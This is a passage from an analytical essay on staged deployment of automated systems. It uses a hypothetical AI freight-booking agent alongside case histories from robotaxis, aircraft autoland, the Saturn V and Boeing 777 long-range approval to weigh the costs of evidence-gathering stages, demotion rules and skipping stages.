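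Changes other than a new model can also invalidate earlier evidence. Sure recommends replaying past actions after a change in authority, evidence, policy or the state of the system. If a carrier redesigns its booking form, the agent's record with the old form no longer shows that it can complete a booking with that carrier.

### When to put the safeguard back

Promotion requires a long clean record, but waiting equally long before demotion would be expensive. The company could bring the clerk back whenever it discovers two wrong bookings in a month:

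| Agent's true failure rate | Chance of two or more wrong bookings in 40 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 13% (break-even) | 97% |

An agent with a 1% failure rate would trigger this demotion rule by chance about once every 16 months. That is acceptable if the clerk is still available. If she isn't, the company has to leave every shipment until morning, which costs about $33,000 a month if the agent was fine. Managers will be reluctant to apply a rule that shuts down the whole service, so the company should arrange a fallback before it removes the safeguard.

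Some events should lead to demotion the first time they happen. If the agent exceeds a limit that the safety case treated as impossible to exceed, that part of the safety case is wrong. Missing or misleading records should also lead to demotion, because the rest of the evidence depends on them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) considered both performance and reporting when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise’s driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023), the DMV accused Cruise of initially leaving out the part of a crash video in which its car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise denied withholding it. The company kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so it returned to an earlier stage instead of stopping altogether.

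Demotion can also apply to only part of the work. On 20 April 2026, the day a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road, the company excluded more roads and conditions with a high risk of flooding while it developed a permanent remedy. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that regulators estimated the fault was present in all nearly 3,800 recalled vehicles. When every vehicle runs the same software, one failure can justify restricting the whole fleet.

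California's rules now make partial demotion easier for the regulator too. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV restrict particular operations instead of suspending a whole permit. The DMV used such a restriction to ban Waymo from freeways in November.

Restoring autonomy after a demotion requires separate evidence. Waymo's earlier return to the freeways began in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and lasted only until the November ban. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban. CBS News reports that the DMV will first review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

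Waymo said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. A single day without a failure would normally show a failure rate below 0.03%. But most of those zones may have been on ordinary streets, where the cars don't face closed lanes at freeway speed. To justify a return to freeways, Waymo would need to count freeway closures separately, starting from zero with the corrected software.

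## Who pays for a stage that yields only evidence?

A shadow run of the freight agent saves nothing, but the company still has to pay for the agent, an engineer to block its bookings, and a clerk to mark its choices. This is an evidence-only stage, which an organisation runs only for what it learns. It is worth running if the result could change the organisation's next decision and the better decision is worth more than the stage costs.

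### What the evidence is worth

Suppose the agent is right either 98% or 95% of the time at each of the five steps, and the company considers the two rates equally likely. The agent earns about $114,000 a year at 98% and loses about $317,000 at 95%. Without evidence of which rate is correct, launching it would lose an average of about $102,000 a year, so the company should leave its shipments until morning.

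If the company knew which agent it had, it would launch only the good one. It would then earn $114,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of about $57,000. That is the most it should pay for the evidence if it looks only one year ahead.

A real test is less informative because the good agent gets about 90% of whole cases right and the bad one about 77%, so a bad agent can score well in a given month by chance. The table uses the pass marks that give the highest average result and assumes the clerk grades every case correctly.

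| What the company knows | Chance of launching a good agent | Chance of launching a bad agent | Average result per year of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it launches | 100% | 100% | −$102,000 |
| At most 5 wrong in 40 shadow cases | 82% | 8% | +$33,000 |
| At most 11 wrong in 80 shadow cases | 92% | 3% | +$47,000 |
| Which agent it has | 100% | 0% | +$57,000 |

Suppose a month of shadow running costs $10,000. Over a single year that includes the testing, one month leaves an average gain of about $20,400 and two months leave about $19,200, so the second month isn't worth buying. Over three years, the gains are about $86,900 and $113,100, so the second month is worth buying. But a longer plan justifies more testing only if the supplier doesn't replace the model in the meantime.

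The company can also wait for the first month's result before it pays for the second month. If the agent gets 10 of the first 40 cases wrong, the chance that it is the good one falls from 50% to about 2%. Even knowing for certain would then be worth only about $2,300 a year.

The $102,000 loss assumes that a company that launches without a shadow run never checks its results. It would probably notice a bad agent within a month or two. A month of live bookings loses about $8,500 on average, which is less than the shadow month costs, and it also tests how real carriers respond. On these figures, the company might do better to skip the shadow run and launch with a firm rule for stopping. But a bad agent would lose $26,400 in that month, and some of the harm may fall on customers. Learning from live mistakes isn't an acceptable alternative where a mistake can kill someone.

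### The right to stop

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, model a project that pays only when every stage is complete. Each stage costs money that the funder can't recover, and reveals more about the size of the final benefit. The funder can stop at any time. Funding a stage therefore brings the project closer to completion and lets the funder decide with better information whether to continue.

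Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ the expected benefit on completion before subtracting that cost, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit is normally distributed and that σ falls in proportion to *C* as the work proceeds. The funder should then continue if

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ μ],

where *Y* is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all values of *Y* that are at least μ. For a project with $100,000 left to spend, the rule gives these limits:

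| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | $79,000 |
| $125,000 | About zero |
| $200,000 | −$104,000 |

A funder who had to commit to the whole project at the start would require an expected benefit of $100,000 in every row. A funder who can stop if the prospects stay poor, and finish only if they turn out well, can justify starting even the project in the last row, which would lose money on average if it were always finished, even if the remaining work were free.

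The result depends on the company learning early enough to save money by stopping. An AI project may spend most of its budget on shadow runs and simulations before the first live booking resolves the main uncertainty, how real carriers respond. The right to stop is then worth much less, so the company should test the most doubtful step as early as it safely can.

Roberts and Weitzman also distinguish compulsory stages from optional ones. An oil company can build a rig without a seismographic test, so the test's only value is the information it provides. The test may be worth buying even if drilling would lose money on average. A shadow run is optional in the same way, unless a regulator or customer requires it.

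Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1987) examines projects whose eventual value changes with the market during the work. Greater uncertainty about that value can be a reason to delay, because the funder can learn about the market without spending anything on the project. The freight company faces both kinds of uncertainty. It has to test its present agent to learn whether the agent reads customs papers reliably, but it can learn whether next quarter's model is better or cheaper by waiting.

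### How aircraft learned to land in fog

Automatic landing is the closest precedent for a long and expensive stage that yields only evidence. Airlines and regulators needed evidence from using the system in clearer weather before they would trust it in fog.

The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) at the end of the Second World War. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, called its work a "long term attack" that would not affect the facilities available in the next few years. An airline could hardly have justified paying for that alone. The unit demonstrated a complete system in 1950 and had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by late 1958. In the system Charnley describes in *Blind Landing*, radio beams guided the aircraft towards the runway, and for the final landing a magnetic cable gave its sideways position and a radio altimeter gave its height.

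Regulators sort low-visibility landings into categories. Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001) explains that in Category II weather, the pilot can still see enough at the decision height to land by hand. At that height, the pilot must climb away unless the runway lights are in sight. In Category III weather, the lights appear only about five seconds before touchdown, so an automatic landing system is compulsory.

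Britain's Air Registration Board required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this from the accident record alone would take 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so engineers had to base their safety case on the system's design.

The long-range Vickers VC10 had two autopilots, and the second took over if monitoring equipment detected a fault in the first. Lumsden explains in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that this brought the reliability required of each autopilot down to a practical level. For example, if the two fail independently and only a double failure is fatal, each can be allowed to fail about once in 3,200 landings. About 9,500 landings without a failure would be enough to show that.

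In practice, the failures weren't independent. The second autopilot was often slightly out of step with the first, and the jolt of the changeover disconnected it too. If that happened in even one changeover in ten, each autopilot would have to fail no more than once in a million landings, and the number of clean landings needed as evidence would rise to three million.

### Landing automatically in good weather

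The VC10's developers introduced automation in two stages. At first, the autopilot controlled only the aircraft's pitch near the ground, including during the flare, when the nose rises just before touchdown. The pilot kept the aircraft aligned with the runway. This was no use in thick fog, because the pilot had to see the runway, but it let the developers study the flare and gave pilots time to gain confidence in it.

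The first phase of trials produced more than 150 automatic touchdowns. One aircraft then landed too far down the runway, and the developers had to reprogram the flare computer. They couldn't finish testing until the winter of 1968–69, because the airline BOAC needed its aircraft for summer passengers. Gathering the evidence therefore meant BOAC had to give up the use of an aircraft, on top of the price of the test flights. The manufacturers later moved much of the work to ground rigs and simulation, and used flights mainly to check the predictions.

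The VC10 received Category II certification in 1969, but BOAC still needed evidence from airline service before the Board of Trade would let it use the lower weather limits. The airline asked pilots to land automatically in good weather to build confidence and experience. Lumsden reports that some experienced erratic behaviour and disconnections. The passengers may not have known they were taking part. British Movietone News' *Autoland* (1968) shows a VC10 landing automatically in London and describes the passengers as unaware of it.

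The system was precise, but it still disconnected unnecessarily too often for Category III. In 1973, BOAC's successor, British Airways, decided to remove it. According to Lumsden, one of the main reasons was almost certainly that the system was little used, because many of BOAC's destinations in Africa and Asia rarely had fog. By the usual count, VC10s had made about 3,500 automatic landings when the airline cut back their use in 1974.

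British European Airways (BEA) had much more to gain, because fog regularly disrupted its short flights to European cities. Its Hawker Siddeley Trident made an automatic touchdown with passengers aboard in 1965 but received Category IIIA approval only in 1972. By 1980, Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even with no fatal accidents, that record would rule out only a rate above 6 fatal accidents per 100,000 landings, about 600 times the target.

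The French airline Air Inter reached the commercial goal first. Airbus dates the first passenger landing in real Category IIIA conditions to 9 January 1969, on a flight from Lyon to Paris, after nearly seven years of tests. The British waited longer for a financial return. *Presidential Address* (1989), a lecture on landing aids, cites a 1976 article titled "Autoland starts to pay off for British Airways". If the title was accurate, the return began about 26 years after BLEU's first demonstration.

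### What airlines still have to demonstrate

An airline that buys a certified aircraft still has to show that its own crews, maintenance and procedures are good enough. FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) sets out one accepted way to do this in the United States. The table shows how an airline with no recent Category II or III experience can reach the lowest limits. Visual range is how far along the runway a pilot can see its markings or lights.

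| Phase | Lowest visual range | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | Ordinary Category I limits | Makes 100 landings with the new system, of which 90% must succeed |
| First validation, six months | 1,200 feet, or 1,000 with suitable equipment | Shows that its maintenance and procedures work |
| Second validation, six months | 700 or 600 feet | Continues to report and correct problems |
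| Full authorisation | 400 or 300 feet | Uses the lowest limits its equipment allows |

An inspector should watch at least 10 of the 100 landings. An airline with at least a year of Category II experience needs only 25 landings for the same aircraft and equipment, followed by a shorter validation.

A failure here usually means an unsatisfactory landing or a disconnection in weather where the pilot can take over, so a 90% success rate is less alarming than it would be if each failure were an accident. The hundred landings can't verify the one-in-ten-million target, but they don't need to, because the aircraft's certification covers the design. The landings test whether the airline can operate and maintain the aircraft.

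Only the first phase is mainly for evidence, and it costs relatively little because the airline can make the landings on flights that passengers have already paid for. During the validation phases, the airline can land in weather that would previously have forced some flights to divert. The freight company could likewise test the agent on daytime rebookings, when a clerk is at the desk to handle them anyway.

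Even so, the demonstration can be too expensive for a small airline. The FAA may reduce the number of landings for a small fleet, and has in the past accepted a simulator for up to half of them. That makes approval affordable, but it means the FAA sometimes accepts less evidence because collecting more would cost too much.

### Who pays and who decides

The arrangement that pays for a stage also affects when it ends:

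| Who bears the cost | Reason to end the stage too early | Reason to continue too long |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the freight company) | The budget runs out, or a good agent could already be earning | Managers don't want to admit that the money was wasted |
| Vendor | Sales begin after promotion, while customers bear the later mistakes | The test keeps a doubtful customer from leaving |
| Public sandbox | Officials want a success to announce | They would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for savings |
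| Insurer | It wants to attract customers before its competitors do | It pays for mistakes but doesn't share the savings |
| Early users | The deployer doesn't feel the cost of mistakes | The deployer has little reason to finish a test that costs it nothing |

A vendor can spread the cost most easily. If ten freight companies use the same agent, a two-month test that costs $20,000 comes to $2,000 per company. But a vendor who also chooses the cases and marks the answers has an incentive to choose easy ones. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, the vendor's physicians supplied the first results.

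An insurer has the opposite bias, and insurance can make the deployer reckless. Suppose the freight company pays $300 per booking for insurance that covers the full $6,000 cost of a mistake. The insurer breaks even when 5% of bookings are wrong, so it wants a lower error rate than the 13% at which the company broke even without insurance. The insured company gains $900 from each right booking and pays only the premium for a wrong one, so it would make money even with an agent that gets 60% of bookings wrong. The insurer therefore needs a say in whether the agent is promoted, or should leave part of each loss with the company.

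Early users can bear the burden of a test without knowing it, as the VC10's passengers did. If the freight company's contracts make customers pay for wrong bookings, the company can call its launch a test and collect evidence at their expense. Asking for consent and offering a lower price would at least give customers a choice. The company should also compensate them for mistakes, because that would give it a financial reason to stop a bad test.

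In the VC10 programme, BOAC paid for much of the evidence from airline service, but the Board of Trade decided whether it was enough to allow lower weather limits. BOAC could still abandon the system whenever it wanted, and its successor airline did. The same division makes sense for AI systems. Whoever pays for a stage should be free to stop paying, but someone who doesn't profit from the system's promotion should decide whether it has passed, by a pass mark both agreed on beforehand.

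Public money is easiest to justify when other organisations can use the results. The FAA gives lower priority to new technology projects that help only one applicant. It also allows federal funding of research that leads to no approval, if the work benefits the government. A public body that paid for the freight company's tests could require the company to publish its error rates and the faults it found.

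Public schemes for testing AI in live use mostly offer supervision and legal relief rather than paying for the stage. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched AI Live Testing in 2025 to help financial firms test systems that are ready to use with customers. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally gives small companies free access to regulatory sandboxes. Sandbox participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for damage to others.

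The Act also permits some real-world tests outside a sandbox for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. These tests can normally last up to six months and be extended once for the same length of time, and the people involved generally have to consent. The Act also requires that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. An all-or-nothing workflow that ends in an irreversible action can't meet that condition, so the systems that are hardest to test cautiously in live use don't qualify.

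## When is it right to skip the intermediate stages?

An organisation may find no useful partial stage, and nobody willing to pay for one that yields only evidence. It can then consider going straight to the full chain. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The intermediate stage has no value to anyone.
2. It has dangers of its own that the full chain would not have.
3. Its evidence would reveal little about how the full chain performs.
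4. Other evidence can take its place.

The argument for skipping a stage can work without some of these. A useful stage may be too dangerous to run, and a stage that earns nothing may still be worth paying for if it produces good evidence. But the argument always needs the other evidence that the system is ready, because a stage's being useless, dangerous or uninformative is only a reason to drop that stage.

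### Google's inattentive drivers

In the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent cars to employees from outside the team. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recounts that the volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, merged, and then let the system drive in a single lane. They had promised in writing to pay attention at all times, and they knew cameras were recording them. Even so, one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. Dave's *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that others napped, put on makeup or played with their phones.

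The team considered ways to keep drivers alert, but the research was discouraging. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed. Google decided to build cars that need no driver, partly for safety and partly to serve people who can't drive.

Google's intermediate stage was useful. Every volunteer said the system made commuting less stressful and tiring, and one said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. The case for skipping the stage therefore rested on its danger, for which Waymo's account provides anecdotes. It gives no figure for how often people stopped paying attention, and it mentions no crashes.

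Google gave up driver assistance as a product but kept supervised driving as a test. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that Waymo continued to use trained backup drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 89 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would normally report to the police, 25 of them under supervision. The company used employees whose job was to watch the road, instead of relying on customers to do it. It also had to wait for revenue, since its public driverless service began only in 2020, eight years after the freeway trial.

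### Does partial driving automation reduce crashes?

Other manufacturers sell cars at the stage Google rejected, partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches. Business Insider names Tesla and Cadillac as examples, and by 2023 more than half of new models in the United States offered partial automation.

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding partial automation did not reduce claims further. Results for BMWs were similar.

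Police records look more favourable, but something other than the automation probably explains why Rogues with partial automation had the lowest crash rate. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

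These studies found no increase in crashes, so they don't confirm Google's fears either. Drivers use partial automation only occasionally, and the records don't show whether it was on, so the studies could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The cars were also five to eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may be better. CBT News' *GM study links advanced safety tech to lower crash and injury rates* reports large benefits across millions of General Motors vehicles, but its main finding combines safety and driver-assistance features, and GM conducted the study with a university.

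The danger of an intermediate stage also depends on its design. Some partially automated driving systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver share the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers who are used to shared steering are more willing to take an active role in difficult situations. An organisation that finds one version of a stage dangerous should therefore try another before skipping the stage.

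Emergency braking is such a version. Like a low-glucose pump that acts only when glucose falls, it acts only when a crash is imminent, so it gives the driver little reason to stop watching. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites insurance research in which cars with emergency braking had 13% fewer property damage claims.

A manufacturer that sells driver assistance earns money early and sees its system on far more roads than a test fleet could cover. But the crash record measures the driver and the system together. Suppose the cars travel a million miles without a crash, and drivers take control 1,000 times. Without the drivers, there might have been no crashes or several hundred. To find out, the manufacturer has to reconstruct each takeover, usually in simulation, and it learns nothing from cases where the driver took control too early for the fault to show.

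Waymo's low crash rate shows that a company can skip driver assistance and still produce a safe system, but not that selling assistance first would have led to a worse one.

### All stages live at once

NASA made a similar choice with the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. It originally planned to launch the rocket with only the first stage live, then with two live stages, and later with all three. The partial flights couldn't have carried anyone to the Moon, so they would have been evidence-only stages, and unusually expensive ones because each flight used up its rocket.

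Mueller (1963), who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, told the agency's centres in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* that he wanted the first flight to have all stages live and carry a complete spacecraft. He had seen this "all-up" testing work on military missiles. NASA was short of money and had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Step-by-step testing would have required four flights, about a year of extra preparation and hundreds of millions of dollars. A more cautious estimate is that all-up testing saved at least several months.

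The rocket engineers in Huntsville were sceptical. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* reports that they had learned the hard way not to introduce more than one major change between test flights. If something breaks when several new stages fly together, the cause is harder to find. But a partial flight is also imperfect evidence, because a rocket with dummy stages may bend and vibrate differently from the real one.

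NASA replaced the partial flights mainly with work on the ground. The first-stage engines ran for an average of 650 seconds on test stands before a launch, although they burn for only 150 seconds in flight. Engineers took the assembled rocket apart after discovering weld flaws in a similar second stage, and the countdown rehearsal took three weeks instead of one. According to *Apollo 4*, NASA also planned 4,098 measurements during the flight, which would have helped to trace a failure. The rocket flew successfully on 9 November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had scheduled.

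Because nobody was on board, a failure would have destroyed a rocket and spacecraft worth about $180 million and delayed the programme, but it would not have killed a crew. NASA skipped the tests of partial rockets, but Mueller's plan still required two successful flights of the complete rocket before astronauts flew.

NASA then relaxed that condition. On the second flight, in April 1968, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA investigated the faults, made changes and put a crew on the third flight that December. The flight succeeded, but an organisation that skips stages should expect similar pressure to relax whatever test remains.

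The freight company could test the complete workflow without risking customers' goods, much as an uncrewed flight avoids risking a crew. It could send 20 crates of worthless packing material on routes where they will miss a connection, and let the agent rebook them with real carriers at night. If each booking costs $300, the test costs $6,000, as much as one wrong booking of real goods. The carriers get paid, and no customer is waiting for the crates. The test wouldn't cover dangerous goods, because the company can't lawfully declare packing material as dangerous.

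### A long-range aircraft without a long record

The Boeing 777 went further than the Saturn V test, because it carried passengers from the start. American rules normally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport where they could land if an engine failed. According to the Federal Register (2003), permission to fly up to 120 minutes away normally required 250,000 engine-hours of reliable operation in the world fleet, and 180 minutes required at least another year at the 120-minute limit.

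Boeing wanted 180-minute approval on the day the 777 entered service. The aircraft would have been useful without that approval, since airlines could have flown it on shorter routes. But its competitors with three or four engines could cross the Pacific immediately, and few airlines wanted to buy a long-range aircraft and wait years to use its range.

FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out five elements to replace the service record:

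| Element | What it required |
|---|---|
| Design | Prevent engine shutdowns, instead of only making them survivable |
| Lessons learned | Remove the causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft |
| Tests | Run one engine of each type through the equivalent of 3,000 flights, and fly a complete aircraft 1,000 times as an airline would |
| Demonstrated reliability | Have only the kinds and numbers of failures expected of aircraft already approved for 180 minutes |
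| Problem tracking | Fix safety problems before approval, and promptly report any that appear later |

The FAA considered none of these sufficient alone. For at least half of the 1,000 flights, the aircraft had to carry a heavily used engine, normally the one from the ground test, so that the FAA could see how an aged engine behaved at altitude.

One critic objected that no test programme could statistically demonstrate the reliability required, and the FAA agreed. The usual standard for 180 minutes was at most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. The 777 had flown a little over 3,000 hours by the spring of 1995, or about 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, those hours would have ruled out only rates above 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the standard.

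The FAA relied instead on what it knew about why engines fail. On earlier long-range twins, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights. Most came from faults in design or manufacture, which thorough testing can find, and few were random. This is a good argument, but it depends on the records of aircraft that had gone through the stages Boeing wanted to skip. A company that launches the first AI agent in a new kind of work has no such records, so it can't tell how many cases it takes for most of the agent's faults to appear.

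Skipping the service period also required a lot of money and testing. Boeing built a $370 million laboratory to test the aircraft's systems, and the extra requirements added nine months to certification. The aircraft flew eight 180-minute test diversions on a single engine. After approval, problem tracking had to continue for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours, the same amount of experience that earlier aircraft had needed before their first extension.

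The FAA approved 180-minute flights in 1995. European regulators allowed 120 minutes at first and 180 only after 20,000 or 50,000 engine-hours, depending on the engine. United Airlines, the first customer, stayed within 120 minutes for a few months to reassure its pilots. In 2003, a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii.

Skipping the intermediate stages began as an exception and became an ordinary option. In the FAA's *Appendix K*, service experience is one of three ways a twin-engine aircraft can qualify. Airlines have a similar choice for their own operations. Boeing (2018) compares a path that starts at 75 or 90 minutes and takes about a year of experience with an accelerated one that allows up to 180 minutes from the start.

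### The price of turning back

In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland examine the same choice for governments, which can introduce economic reforms together or one after another when nobody knows how well they will work. A government that starts with one reform learns from it and can reverse it more easily than a whole package, which favours gradual change. When the reforms depend strongly on one another, however, there is reason to introduce them together, because a half-reformed economy may work worse than either the old one or the new one.

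When reforms depend on each other, a gradual start can also create pressure to continue. If the halfway state is unpleasant, people may accept the next reform to escape it. A government may welcome that pressure, but in a staged AI deployment it adds to the temptation to overrate the evidence.

A simple formula in the same spirit compares the two routes. Let *p* be the probability that the full chain is good enough, and *s* the chance that the intermediate stage exposes it if it isn't. *D* is the damage a bad system does before the organisation stops it, and *R* is the extra cost of reversing a full launch. *L* is the net cost of the stage, including any harm it does, and *d* is what the organisation loses while a good system waits. If the stage never rejects a good system, it is worth running when

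*s*(1 − *p*)(*D* + *R*) > *L* + *pd*.

At the freight desk, a shadow month costs $10,000 and exposes a bad agent 92% of the time. A bad agent loses $26,400 in a live month, and a good one earns about $9,500. Suppose the company would stop a bad agent after one month:

| Chance that the agent is good | Extra cost of reversing | Loss the stage avoids | Cost of the stage, with delay | Better choice |
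|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | $12,100 | $14,800 | Skip |
| 50% | $20,000 | $21,300 | $14,800 | Run the stage |
| 90% | $20,000 | $4,300 | $18,600 | Skip |

The $20,000 might be the cost of rehiring and training staff the company let go when it launched the agent. If the company instead keeps them for a month after launch, it can go back to using them cheaply, and skipping the intermediate stages becomes more reasonable.

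The formula works for losses that the company can pay for, so it isn't enough on its own if a bad system could kill someone.

### A convenient claim

The team that wants to launch will often supply both the 90% estimate and the claim that the intermediate stage is worthless. If the organisation believes the claim, it will skip the stage and never collect the results that might have proved the team wrong.

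A motive to launch early doesn't make the claim false. Boeing wanted to sell aircraft, and it was right that testing could replace the service period. Google had less to gain from its claim, because it gave up a product that its testers liked. But an organisation can check such claims without judging anyone's motives.

An organization can start by offering the partial product to people who might use it. The freight company could give its morning list to the clerks for a week and time their work. This would take little effort and might show that the list saves no time. Someone outside the launch team should also propose other ways to divide the workflow.

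If a team wants to skip a stage because the evidence from that stage wouldn't transfer, the evidence it offers instead has to meet the same standard. For example, a team that rejects a month of shadow running because "real carriers behave differently" can't then cite its simulation as proof that the agent handles carriers well.

The organisation can also ask whether the team would still want to skip the stages if doing so saved no time. Boeing accepted a longer certification in exchange for dropping the service period. If a team loses interest in skipping once it has to run replacement tests, it probably wanted an earlier launch more than a better source of evidence.

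### When to skip, and when not to automate

Skipping a stage is reasonable if the organisation can meet all of these conditions:

- Someone who gains nothing from an early launch has looked for a useful or safer version of the stage and found none.
- For each thing the stage would have tested, the organisation can name the evidence that replaces it.
- The first live runs of the full chain can fail without causing harm that the organisation, or anyone else affected, can't recover from.
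- The organisation can stop the system at once and return to the old way of working.
- It will track problems after the launch for at least as many cases as the skipped stage would have covered.

The freight company could meet the conditions for skipping the intermediate stages on cheap domestic loads. Night-time approval is useful only if the company pays someone to be awake, the packing crates and old documents can test most of what approval would have tested, and a wrong booking costs $1,500. For international loads, a mistake costs $12,000, and the crates provide no evidence about dangerous goods or difficult customs papers. If the company can't afford a reviewer for those loads, it should leave them until morning.

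A company can always leave work unautomated, and it should compare that option with the agent on the same terms. An on-call clerk who makes the bookings herself might charge $120 a case. If she makes no mistakes, the desk earns $31,200 a month, slightly more than with an agent that gets 98% of whole cases right. The company might also pay carriers $100 per shipment to hold space until a clerk arrives at 8. If that worked for all 40 shipments, the desk would earn $32,000 a month, and the chain would no longer be all-or-nothing because people could take part again.

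Keeping the present way of working can also do harm. American roads killed an estimated 36,640 people in 2025, so delaying a driverless system that is safer means more deaths. At the freight desk, waiting costs the company at most $36,000 a month in savings it has never had. The company can keep the morning routine for now and test the next model on the old cases when it arrives.
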